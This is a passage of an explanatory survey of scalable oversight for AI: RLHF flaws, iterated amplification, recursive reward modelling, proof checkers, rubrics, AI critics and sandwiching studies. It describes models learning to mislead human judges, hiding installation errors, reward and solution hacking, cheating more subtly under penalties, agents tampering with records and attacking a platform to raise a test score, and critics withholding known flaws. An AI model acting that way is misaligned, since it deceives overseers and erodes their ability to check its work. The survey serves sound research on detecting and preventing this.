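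Wen and colleagues defend their design in a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They write that they withheld the passage from the reward model because real judges don't have time to check long sources. That's true of many judges, but it doesn't justify withholding the passage from the trained model. They defend that choice by saying that developers without the computing power of the largest companies commonly cut long inputs. Even so, a developer who wanted correct answers would try to give the model enough text to find them. The reading result shows what can happen when neither the trained model nor the reward model has access to the facts, but it is weak evidence about ordinary RLHF.

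The programming result holds up better. The code also cut about 30% of the problem descriptions, and a cap on program length may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Still, Chandna and colleagues would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect, though they didn't repeat the study with human judges. The result also rests on only ten students, and the rise in their error rates was barely significant (p = 0.049). Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test how the effect varies with the judges' skill, or whether feedback more detailed than "right" or "wrong" would have been harder to exploit.

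### Judges who see only part of what happened

The human judges in Wen and colleagues' study had the evidence but little time to use it. In Lang and colleagues' model, the judge never sees some of the evidence and has to guess what it shows. Ordinary RLHF then favours the system whose work looks best to her, even with unlimited comparisons.

The mathematics compares this system with the one whose work really is best. Call the average true value of a system's work *J* and the average value it appears to have *J*<sub>obs</sub>. Judges overestimate some of the work and underestimate some of it, so

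$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = \text{average overestimation} - \text{average underestimation}$$

If the two systems differ, the one that RLHF favours looks better but is worse, so the left side of the equation, and therefore the right, must be larger for it. This means that the judge overestimates this system more than the other, which Lang and colleagues call *deceptive inflation*, underestimates it less, which they call *overjustification*, or both. The theorem assumes that events fully determine what the judge sees.

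Overjustification is harmful even though it corrects an underestimate, because it takes effort away from the task. Lang and colleagues give the example of a PhD student who meets her supervisor for an hour each week. She could summarise her work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the meeting on what to do next. If she spends the whole hour proving how hard she worked, her supervisor is better informed, but the project suffers.

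They illustrate both failures with an assistant that installs software while the judge reads a log. In one version, the assistant can hide error messages. When a package doesn't appear in the log, the judge has to guess whether the assistant skipped it or hid a failed installation. If she tends to assume it was skipped, she prefers a missing entry to a visible error, and training teaches the assistant to hide its errors. In the other version, successful installations don't appear in the log by default. A judge who suspects that a missing entry means skipped work will favour an assistant that fills the log with details she would rather not read. So telling judges to be more suspicious can reduce deceptive inflation in the first case but cause overjustification in the second.

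Developers could correct for what the judge doesn't see if they knew exactly what she would believe after each observation, because they could then work backwards from her verdicts to her actual goals. Lang and colleagues tried this on four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF failed. The method found the best behaviour in three of them, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. In some cases, two different goals would produce the same verdict in every possible comparison, so no amount of data could show which one the judge had. Real developers would also have to find out what she believes, though Lang and colleagues prove that small mistakes about this do little harm when the verdicts identify a single goal.

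### What the usual remedies repair

A reward model can be wrong because it predicts the judge badly or because the judge herself is wrong:

$$\text{reward} - \text{truth} = (\text{reward} - \text{judge}) + (\text{judge} - \text{truth})$$

Larger reward models reduce the first term. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the larger models predicted the judge better, and the true score peaked higher before it fell. But a reward model that predicted the judge perfectly would also reproduce all her mistakes. In the opening example, it would accept 40% of the wrong answers, as she does.

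More labels also reduce the first term. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, and that true scores improved with more data after that. The gains diminish quickly, though. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, show in a simplified model that the largest possible improvement in true quality grows roughly as

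$$\sqrt{\min\{K, \log M\}}$$

where *K* is the KL divergence that training allows and *M* is the number of comparisons. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log *M*, so it raises this limit by only about 41%. The formula also fitted their experiments, in which a reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied up to 300,000 comparisons. As in Gao and colleagues' study, that model's scores counted as the truth, so even this slow improvement assumes a judge without systematic errors.

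It helps to collect fresh labels by having judges compare outputs from the current version of the trained model. The model may now produce answers unlike any in the original data, and the reward model's scores for these may be badly wrong. Suppose the rare feature that adds ten points is one the judge would dislike if she saw it. Once she has compared a few answers with that feature, the reward model can learn to mark them down. But if the feature fools her too, fresh labels teach the reward model to keep rewarding it.

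Limiting drift leaves both errors in place and stops training before the model has moved far enough to exploit the worst of them. Gao and colleagues found that the drift penalty had much the same effect as stopping early and didn't raise the true score at any given amount of drift, although they warn that this result may depend on their settings. The limit helps most when the worst errors lie far from the model's normal behaviour. It helps much less when judges are wrong about ordinary answers, as with a common misconception, because the model can give those answers more often without drifting far. A strict limit also prevents genuine improvement.

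Google DeepMind's David Lindner, interviewed by Filan (2025), describes another remedy, called MONA, for exploits that take several steps, each setting up the next. MONA trains the model to choose each action according to whether a person thinks it is a good idea, rather than according to the reward it leads to later. This removes the incentive to set up an exploit for later reward, but the person still has to recognise a bad action.

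None of these methods gives the judge knowledge she lacks. Training on the answer key worked in Wen and colleagues' experiment, but tasks that people can't evaluate have no answer key.

### Penalising cheating

Developers can also penalise a model when they catch it cheating, but Paul Christiano, a co-inventor of RLHF and now a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, thinks this can backfire. According to the host Rob Wiblin's summary in Christiano and Wiblin, penalised models "sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly rather than stop". In his Hinton Lectures in November 2026, Christiano argued that there is a high risk of AI systems taking control from humans within three years, partly because training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them.

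Subtle cheating can earn a model more than honesty when a task is hard. Suppose a model earns 1 point for a success or for cheating that goes undetected, nothing for an honest failure, and −1 if the judge catches it cheating. If the judge catches 90% of blatant cheating and 10% of subtle cheating, blatant cheating earns −0.8 points on average and subtle cheating earns 0.8. Honest attempts earn 0.2 on a task where they succeed 20% of the time, so subtle cheating is the best strategy there. Honesty is the best strategy on an easier task where honest attempts succeed 90% of the time and earn 0.9. A penalty of more than 7 points would make honesty the better strategy even on the harder task. But no penalty deters cheating that the judge never catches, and a heavy penalty does more harm when the judge mistakenly accuses an honest model.

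Some evidence fits Christiano's claim. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, the trained model made fewer of the errors that judges habitually looked for, without writing more correct programs. Beren (2026) writes in *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* that reward hacking has become much worse and more sophisticated as developers have scaled up training. Penalties may not be the cause, since a more capable model can find subtler exploits anyway. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports an example from Christiano's first lecture, in which AI agents in a cybersecurity test tampered with records and attacked the platform Hugging Face to get a good score. This is alarming evidence of cheating, but it doesn't show that earlier penalties taught the agents to cheat.

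Penalties might also work only where developers apply them. The blogger thezvi argues in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment* that teaching a model to behave well in one set of situations can fix the problem there without fixing it elsewhere. The cheating that remains would not necessarily be more subtle.

By contrast, Chandna and colleagues' rerun shows that training on an imperfect reward can make a model much more accurate when it has the information it needs. The rerun didn't test penalties for cheating, but it fits the calculation above, in which honesty is the better strategy when honest attempts usually succeed. A direct test of Christiano's claim would penalise only the cheating that a weak check catches, then use a stronger check to see whether total cheating had fallen.

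Christiano worries mainly about harder tasks, where honest attempts often fail and people struggle to spot subtle cheating. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, he says RLHF "will probably break down at some point". He also expects much of AI development to become so hard for people to follow that they will have to rely on AI systems to review other AI systems.

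## Breaking a task into parts that a person or program can check

A person who can't judge a whole piece of work may still be able to judge parts of it. A planner who can't compare two transit systems in an afternoon could compare two cost estimates for a tunnel, or check a claim that one design leaves a district without buses. If AI systems answered enough of these small questions well, she might reach a sound judgement on the whole. Two proposals from 2018 turn this idea into training methods.

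### Iterated amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed *iterated amplification*, in which a person breaks a hard question into easier ones. Copies of the model being trained answer these, and the person uses their answers to answer the original question. The model then learns to give that final answer without the intermediate steps. This makes it slightly better, so its copies are more useful to the person on the next question.

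The transit comparison could start with three subquestions: which design is more useful, which costs less, and what could go wrong with each. The question about usefulness splits into questions about routes, capacity and delays. When the person combines the answers, she has to decide how much extra cost a shorter journey is worth. The model is supposed to learn such value judgements from her along with the facts, since nothing else in the training defines a good answer.

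No person could do this for millions of questions, so a second model learns to do her part. Training runs four processes at once:

1. The person answers sample questions with the trained model's help, and the system records every subquestion and answer.
2. An imitator model learns from these records to choose subquestions and combine answers as she does.
3. The imitator and the trained model together answer many more questions.
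4. The trained model learns to reproduce those answers on its own.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy problems. In one, the model gets a rule for shuffling up to 64 items and has to work out where an item ends up after many repeats. To find where it lands after 20 repeats, the system first finds where it lands after 10, and then where an item starting from there lands after another 10. At first, the model answered at random. It learned the answers for two or three repeats first, because those need only a few direct look-ups, and built up to more repeats from there.

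The model learned all five problems almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers, though each question took about twice the computation. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question, depending on the problem, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn stably from its own earlier answers. But a hard-coded program took the place of the person, so the experiment provides no evidence that people can split up real tasks, a limitation stated in the paper.

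Splitting a task into parts doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies of a model working together do 10% better than one copy alone, their combined answer is still worth learning from. But the copies must be able to answer the subquestions, so training has to cover every kind of subquestion that comes up, as well as the questions people want answered.

### Recursive reward modelling

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed splitting up the evaluation rather than the task. In *recursive reward modelling*, the trained model does the whole task, and AI helpers assist the person who judges the result. Developers first train a helper on a task that people can judge unaided. That helper then helps people judge a harder task, the model trained on that task helps them judge a harder one still, and so on.

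One example is a model that writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take a judge far too long, so one helper model summarises the plot, another traces how the characters develop, and others check the grammar or the flow of the prose. The judge reads their reports and decides which draft is better. Ordinary RLHF then trains the writing model on her decisions. The helpers are trained the same way, on people's judgements of their summaries and reports.

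This works only if each helper's job is easier than the task it helps to judge. Leike and colleagues compare it to a class of problems in computer science whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. For example, it can take a very long time to find a round trip that visits every point on a map exactly once, but anyone can quickly check a proposed route. In logical notation, a judge working alone can handle questions of the form "is there an *x* that passes the check?", or

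$$\exists x\; \varphi(x)$$

With one helper, she can handle questions such as "is there a plan *x* that survives every objection *y*?":

$$\exists x\, \forall y\; \varphi(x, y)$$

Each additional helper adds a layer. Nearly every formal statement that mathematicians care about has this form with a finite number of layers, so the method could in principle cover a very wide range of tasks. But the comparison assumes that the helper finds the objection that matters and that the judge assesses it correctly.

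The judge also has to check everything that matters. If no helper checks whether the novel plagiarises another book, the model writing the novel can learn to plagiarise without losing reward. Leike and colleagues suggest that one AI system could propose how to divide up the evaluation while another looks for aspects the first has left out. They leave open whether a helper's small mistakes lead to larger ones in the model trained with its help.

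### A test on whole novels

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI combined elements of both proposals on a real task in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). They trained GPT-3 to summarise novels averaging more than 100,000 words. GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, and people needed over 12 hours on average to read a book and another hour to summarise it.

A simple program cut each book into about 200 passages of around 600 tokens, and the model summarised each one. The program then joined these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarised each group. Reaching a single summary of the book usually took three rounds of combining. The program also showed the model summaries of earlier parts to help it follow the story.

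People supervised every level by writing sample summaries and comparing pairs of summaries written by the model. The judges considered only the text the model had been given. At the second level, for instance, a judge compared two summaries of a dozen shorter summaries without consulting the book. Judging or writing one of these summaries was more than 50 times faster than reading and summarising a whole book.

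For the final test, Wu and colleagues chose 40 popular books published in 2020, which the model had not seen in training. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and more than 15% scored 5. Human summaries sometimes got these scores too, but on average the model's summaries were much worse, and many read like a list of events.

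Whole-book summaries got lower ratings than any single step. A judge who sees only the lower-level summaries can't tell when one of them is wrong, so she rewards the model for repeating the mistake. Judges also agreed with each other less when the summaries were less coherent, which made the training data worse at the higher levels.

Training on those higher levels brought little benefit. A model trained only on the opening of each book, up to the first combined summary, did about as well as one trained on the whole process. The last model trained on the whole process was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues had several theories but no good explanation, and couldn't rule out a bug.

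The researchers considered letting judges go back to the book whenever the summaries seemed confused or contradictory. This would have been closer to recursive reward modelling, because the summaries would have helped the judge find the evidence instead of replacing it. They decided against it because their models could read only a little text at once and because it would have made the judges' work and the software more complicated.

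### Why small errors matter

Suppose a conclusion depends on 100 judgements, each of which is right 99% of the time, and their errors are independent. The probability that all 100 are right is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

Raising this to 95% would require judgements that are right about 99.95% of the time, or one mistake in 2,000.

Extra checking can reduce errors if the checkers make different mistakes. If three people make each judgement independently and the majority decides, the error rate falls from 1% to about 0.03%, and the chance that all 100 judgements are right rises to 97%.

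How much a mistake matters depends on how the parts fit together. Most errors in passage summaries do little harm to a book summary, because they concern details that the next level leaves out. If the book summary needed all 200 passage summaries to be right, and each was 99% reliable, it would succeed only 13% of the time. Errors matter much more in a proof, because one false step can invalidate it. In Christiano and colleagues' shuffling problem, an answer built from two 99% reliable answers is only about 98% reliable, and the model then learns from that answer.

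### Tasks that don't split cleanly

Some parts of a task can't be understood in isolation. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he means a dance, but a model that saw only the passage reported a marriage proposal. The same problem can span a whole mystery novel, where a detail in chapter two may not seem important until the last chapter.

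The evidence can also be spread so thinly that no part contains enough to notice. Wu and colleagues mention love or resentment that builds slowly and is a main theme of a book, though each hint of it is too minor for a chapter summary. More accurate summaries wouldn't solve this, because the theme could be lost even if every chapter's summary were reasonable. The same could happen with a large program in which each component is safe alone but two of them together let an attacker in.

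A model could learn where to split a task instead of following a fixed rule, and could ask new questions as answers come in. This would help with the mystery novel, because someone who reaches the last chapter could go back and ask about chapter two. It would help less with thinly spread evidence, because someone has to suspect a pattern before asking about it. Debate has a similar problem when the argument is long.

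### Dividing questions by expertise

Sometimes nobody knows enough to answer a question, but several people can each rule out a possible answer. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient doesn't have heart disease without knowing what the patient does have. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025; ICLR 2026) shows how to measure an AI system's accuracy from such judgements.

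A multiple-choice question might have four possible diagnoses, each from a different specialty. The organisers pick one of the four specialists at random and ask whether the right answer is in her field. About a quarter of the time she will say yes, which identifies the correct answer. Otherwise she will say no, which rules out one of the three wrong answers, each with equal probability.

If the AI system answered correctly, it can't have chosen the excluded answer. If it answered wrongly, there is a one-in-three chance that it did. Each error that the specialists catch therefore stands for about three errors in total. Suppose they exclude one answer on each of 300 questions, and the system chose the excluded answer on 30. It probably got about 90 wrong, so its accuracy is about 70%. With *K* options, and *q* for the share of questions on which the system avoided the excluded answer, the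 general formula is

$$\hat{A} = (K-1)q - (K-2)$$

Here *K* is 4 and *q* is 0.9, which gives 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7.

The estimate is right on average but less precise than one based on correct answers. Yin and colleagues show that matching the precision of one correct answer takes 1 + (K−2)/A exclusions, where *K* is the number of options and *A* is the system's true accuracy. That is about four exclusions in this example, and 71 with 16 options and 20% accuracy.

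They tested the formula on standard benchmarks with small OpenAI models, comparing exclusions alone with a weighted combination of exclusions and correct answers. The figures after ± are standard deviations across three runs.

| Benchmark | Accuracy on full answer key | Estimate from exclusions alone | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 78.0% | 77.0% ± 12.5 | 78.0% ± 1.6 |
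| MedQA-USMLE (medicine) | 92.7% | 92.7% ± 1.5 | 91.9% ± 1.1 |
| GPQA (science) | 59.5% | 59.2% ± 3.8 | 65.1% ± 1.4 |
| MATH (multiple choice) | 44.2% | 48.4% ± 10.8 | 44.9% ± 3.8 |

The combined estimate was usually close and much steadier. It was nearly six points too high on GPQA, where the samples were smallest and the estimate from the correct answers alone was also too high.

Yin and colleagues also used exclusions to guide two automated methods that search for better ways to organise a language model's work. The resulting systems outperformed hand-designed ones on three benchmarks. The researchers tried two versions of the score and reported whichever did better, which slightly inflates the results. The search changed how the system used the model without retraining it.

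No specialist took part in any of this. The researchers generated the exclusions from answer keys, so every exclusion was as reliable as the key. Real specialists will sometimes reject a correct answer. If they do so 10% of the time when the right answer is in their own field, an AI system that never makes a mistake will appear to be right only about 90% of the time, no matter how many exclusions the researchers collect.

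The method also needs questions whose possible answers fall into separate fields, such as which of several software components, each with its own engineers, contains a fault. It doesn't suit the malpractice case that Irving and Askell describe, where one judgement requires knowledge of both medicine and law, so neither the doctor nor the lawyer can rule out an answer alone.

### Proof checkers

A proof checker is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows by fixed rules of logic. Lean, a programming language designed for this, can check a proof with 100,000 steps as reliably as one with ten. Someone first has to *formalise* the argument, which means writing both the theorem and its proof in that language.

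A person must still judge whether the formal statement means what its author intended. The twin prime conjecture says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, as 11 and 13 do. A formal version could say that for every number *n*, there is a prime *p* larger than *n* such that *p* + 2 is also prime. If someone forgets the words "larger than *n*", the primes 3 and 5 are enough to make the statement true. The checker will then accept a one-line proof that does not settle the conjecture.

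A model that writes its own formal statements during training can hack the reward by writing ones that are easy to prove, so a person should settle the statement before the model starts on the proof. This still takes expertise, because the definitions in research mathematics can be intricate, but reading one statement carefully is usually far less work than checking a long proof.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, in Free Press Journal, reports that they cover 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of computing in ChatGPT Pro. The manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known problem in theoretical computer science.

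Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results were formalised in Lean. Their logic is very likely sound, and the main remaining questions are whether the formal statements match the manuscripts' claims and whether the results are new and important. The rest need a mathematician to check the argument. OpenAI has said some of the unformalised results could contain errors. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative as saying that about half of the results were released without full verification, which may not be the same as lacking a Lean proof.

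Errors turned up within a day. On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, the kind of mistake that a proof checker catches. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 of the remaining 719 manuscripts to correct proofs and clarify their assumptions. It told reporters that it had found the problems in an internal audit.

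Other mathematicians had barely begun to check the rest by mid-October. OpenAI consulted an independent panel of mathematicians about the release, but according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the panel has not endorsed the findings, and major results usually take months or years to review. Some manuscripts may be too unclear to review. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026) summarises an article in The Conversation whose author asked a senior colleague to try to read one on a problem that had long interested him. The colleague said he would have rejected it immediately if a journal had sent it to him.

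Formalising every step would settle whether the logic is valid, and may not take long. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to develop its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and another 17 hours to formalise and verify it.

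A proof checker tests only whether a theorem follows, so people would still have to judge whether its ideas are original and properly credited. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a smaller release in August 2026, came with a Lean proof of every result. Experts who read the work told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, although OpenAI had said that nobody had made progress on the main results for at least a decade.

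### Right answers from invalid reasoning

Most verifiable rewards in mathematics and science are much cruder than a formal proof because they check only the model's final answer. The benchmark audits show that answer keys can be wrong, and even with a correct key, a model can earn full marks for a lucky guess.

*Process supervision* scores the steps as well. In the best-known study, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people mark each step in a model's solutions to competition mathematics problems, then trained a reward model on about 800,000 of these marks. The reward model estimated the chance that each step was right and multiplied these chances to score the whole solution, so one step with a low chance gave the solution a low score. When it picked the best of 1,860 attempts at each problem, its choice was correct 78% of the time, compared with 72%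 for a reward model trained only on whether final answers were correct.

Earlier work by Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) suggests that the main benefit of rewarding steps is better reasoning. On school word problems, rewarding only final answers led to about as many correct answers as rewarding steps, but getting the steps right required feedback on them or a reward model that imitated such feedback. People can give this feedback for school mathematics, but a single step of a research-level proof may be too hard for most of them to check. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about its attempts at ten research-level problems, says correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

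A solution can also contain only valid steps and still avoid the reasoning that the problem was meant to test. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, call this *solution hacking*. It includes guessing a formula from memory and checking that it fits, or trying numbers until one works. They estimated how often it happens by having a panel of AI judges examine solutions from leading models. The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, 28.3% at competition level and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. Among answers counted as correct on the competition and exam problems, the flagged share ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for the much weaker GPT-4.1.

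Some of these answers are well supported. In one example, a model must find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. It takes the number's sixth root and tests nearby odd numbers to find the primes. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because it bypasses the intended number theory. But every number has only one prime factorisation, so the answer is certain once the model has confirmed that the six numbers are prime and have the right product. A trainer should reward this solution if they need the factors, but not if they are testing whether the model can reason about number theory.

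The figures are also rough. The panel agreed with human experts' labels on about 75% of 300 solutions, and on the same share of the 120 that Ren and colleagues had not used to develop it. It missed 39% of the hacks the experts identified and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. Ren and colleagues treat all their rates as lower bounds because the panel misses more than it wrongly flags. This doesn't hold for models that rarely take shortcuts, since even a model that never took one could have up to 17% of its solutions flagged. Kimi K3's rate, for example, was only 12.3%.

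Telling models not to use shortcuts gives better evidence that shortcuts inflate scores. Ren and colleagues gave three leading models instructions that discouraged shortcuts and allowed them to say they couldn't solve a problem rigorously. Under the strictest instructions, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models declined to answer 22.5% of the time. The share of answers that were both correct and free of shortcuts fell much less, from 34.7% to 31.3%. Most of the lost accuracy had therefore come from solutions that the panel judged to have used shortcuts.

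The kind of answer a question requires may matter too. The flagged share was 16% on a physics benchmark but 42% on the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, although both are hard. Ren and colleagues suggest that a whole number is easier to guess and check than a formula, though they haven't shown that this explains the difference. If it does, developers could reduce shortcuts by choosing questions whose answers are hard to guess.

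### Expert-written rubrics

Many tasks have neither an answer key nor a formal proof, but an expert can still write a *rubric*, which lists what a good answer should contain and assigns points to each item. A person or an AI judge decides which items an answer satisfies, and the total becomes the reward. The judge can use the same rubric to score thousands of answers without further help from the expert.

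Rubrics work best for requirements that an expert can name in advance and someone else can recognise. For a question about chest pain, a doctor could write a rubric that gives points for asking how long the pain has lasted and for advising the patient to call an ambulance. The judge then has to check for each item, including those whose absence she might miss in a fluent answer. The rubric also shows developers why an answer lost points, which a single preference between two answers doesn't.

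A model is not rewarded for meeting a requirement that isn't on the list, so it can learn to ignore that requirement, a problem Leike and colleagues warn about in any incomplete evaluation. An answer could satisfy every item on the doctor's list and still recommend a dangerous dose of a drug. She could add an item about doses, but she can't list every possible dangerous remark. The list also favors long answers, because a model that mentions everything will satisfy more items than one that picks out what matters to this patient.

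Adding up points can hide a fatal mistake. If a rubric has ten equal items and one of them is "doesn't recommend anything dangerous", an answer that fails it can still score nine out of ten. Requiring every item avoids this, but then the judge's errors accumulate. With 20 items, each judged correctly 99% of the time, a perfect answer would pass only 82% of the time. An expert can make a few items compulsory and give points for the rest, if she knows beforehand which failures are unacceptable.

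Some qualities are also hard to reduce to rules. Wu and colleagues gave their judges criteria for coverage, accuracy and coherence. They also asked for summaries that described larger themes, but left the judges to decide how important this was. Ren and colleagues found that the same technique could be legitimate in one solution and a shortcut in another. Checking cases one by one is a valid proof if the solution covers them all but a guess if it stops at the first one that works, so a rule against the technique would penalise valid proofs too. Ren and colleagues revised the instructions for their AI judges to allow for such exceptions and combined the verdicts of several judges, but this raised agreement with the experts only from 71.6% to 75.4%.

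## Giving human judges an AI critic

A rubric can miss faults that its author didn't foresee. A *critic* is a model that lists possible flaws in a particular answer, so the judge can check those flaws instead of searching the whole answer. For example, if a critic flags line 840 of a 2,000-line program for dividing by the number of customers, which can be zero, the judge only has to read that line and run the program with no customers.

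An AI critic can help a human judge only if it can find the flaw, the judge can check it, and the critic reports honestly. The judge also has to decide what to conclude when the critic reports nothing. Suppose half of all answers are flawed, and a critic reports 80% of flaws and never invents one. When it reports nothing, there is still a one-in-six chance that the answer is flawed. If the critic withholds flaws on purpose, its silence is not evidence that the answer is sound. A critic that invents flaws is also a problem, because the judge may need as much knowledge to dismiss a false criticism as to confirm a true one.

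### Finding planted flaws

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained and tested a model at OpenAI that both wrote short summaries of one aspect of a text and criticised such summaries. In one example, a summary set a story in a medieval kingdom, and the model's critique was that the kingdom is in a video game. Anyone can confirm this from the text, which names the game.

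To test whether critiques help people, the researchers had some people write summaries with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. Other people then listed all the faults they could see. They found the planted flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time when shown eight critiques from the model. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of the faults listed with the critiques to be valid, compared with 73% of those listed without them, so people weren't simply accepting whatever the model suggested. Seeing critiques also lowered people's average rating of the model's own summaries from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

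These are good results for a model from 2022, though judges with help still missed more than half of the planted flaws, and most of the extra faults they found were minor. The task also suited the method, because the texts were at most a few thousand words long and the judges had unlimited time to check any criticism they wanted to.

The model could often criticise its own summaries. Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but their ability to criticise them increased faster than the difficulty did.

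Saunders and colleagues also looked for flaws that a model could recognise but didn't state. They chose between the model's summaries in two ways. In one, the model estimated the probability that each summary was flawed, and the researchers kept the summary with the lowest estimate. In the other, the model wrote critiques, people judged whether these were valid and how serious they were, and the researchers kept the summary that did best on those judgements. The probability estimates picked better summaries. The model therefore had some information about quality that its critiques didn't convey to people, and this gap didn't clearly shrink in larger models. A judge can't check a probability the way she can check a named flaw, so she can't use this information.

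### Code critics and invented bugs

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to critique computer code. They tested it on programs into which people had inserted bugs. It caught many more of these bugs than human contractors did, although the contractors spent a median of 50 minutes per task. Contractors also preferred its critiques to those of other contractors.

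The inserted bugs are better evidence than the contractors' preferences. The contractors had considerable experience programming in Python, but they lacked the specialist knowledge that some tasks required. Someone who can't find a bug for that reason may also struggle to tell a real bug from a plausible but invented one.

CriticGPT reported some bugs that did not exist. A critic that reports more problems will catch more real ones but also raise more false alarms, so its developers have to choose a balance. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it caught alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, so their main contribution was to filter out its false reports.

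Counting correct verdicts can hide a judge's trust in false criticism. If a critic invents a bug in a program that contains a different one, a judge who believes the critic will reject the program, and her verdict will count as correct. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) therefore provides a collection of long solutions in which experts marked the actual errors. Part of the collection consists of arguments that correctly call a program faulty but give the wrong reason. A judge who accepts such arguments will score well if most programs are faulty but poorly if most of them work.

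### Sandwiching

Tests with planted flaws measure only whether judges can find the kinds of flaw that people think to plant. In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a broader test called *sandwiching*. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts then assess the result. The non-experts are in the position everyone would be in with a model more capable than any expert, except that the experts can tell them whether they succeeded.

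Cotra's example is medical advice. A language model was trained on a lot of medical research and a lot of nonsense. Could people with no medical training get it to give only sound advice, without consulting doctors or textbooks? They might accept only the answers it gives consistently, and doctors would then judge how well this worked.

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in 2022, with an answer key in place of the experts. People could question a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters however they liked, so it was a general helper and not only a critic. One group answered four-option exam questions from MMLU, a test covering many subjects. The other answered questions about long stories from a test called QuALITY, under the five-minute limit described earlier.

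| | Exam questions (MMLU) | Story questions (QuALITY) |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best method tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

On both tasks, people with the model scored about ten points higher than either did alone. The study was very small, with four people per task. Each group started with five, but the researchers excluded one person from each because sandwiching requires participants who do worse than the model, and these two scored higher than it without help (84% and 89%). The participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which nobody could show them on a task beyond human knowledge.

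The participants' confidence rose faster than their accuracy. On the exam questions, average confidence went from 54% without the model to 80% with it. When the weighted vote's confidence was at the scale's maximum of 99%, its answer was right only 81% of the time. Bowman and colleagues mention participants who accepted false claims because the claims sounded plausible and there was no way to check them.

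### What the judges already knew

A person can do better than the model without evaluating anything it writes. She answers the questions she knows and copies the model's answer to the rest. Suppose the participants guessed at random whenever they didn't know an answer. To score 57.2% with four options, they would have to know about 43% of the answers. If they gave those and copied the model on the other 57%, where it was also right 57.2% of the time, their score would be

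$$0.43 + 0.57 \times 0.572 \approx 0.756$$

They actually scored 75.4%. Such a close match is partly luck, since the calculation assumes that people can always tell when they know the answer, and that the model is as accurate on the questions they can't answer as on those they can. But the calculation shows that people could get this exam result without any skill at catching the model's mistakes.

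In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) found some evidence for this explanation in the original transcripts. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on exam questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong. A replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern. If cross-examining the model had been the key to success, longer conversations should have helped. But hard questions probably lead to both long conversations and wrong answers, so the pattern is weak evidence by itself. The paper claims only that the strategy "likely contributed" to the result.

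On the story questions, by contrast, nobody knew the answers beforehand, and the length of the conversation made no difference to accuracy. Participants asked the model for quotations and looked them up in the story, or searched the text for a distinctive word the model had used. This part of the 2022 result is the better argument for assistance because it relies on people checking evidence the model finds, not on their knowing things the model doesn't.

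Copying the model when in doubt stops helping as models improve. If the model in the calculation had correctly answered every question the participants knew the answer to, their answers would have added nothing to its score.

### Two experiments with harder questions

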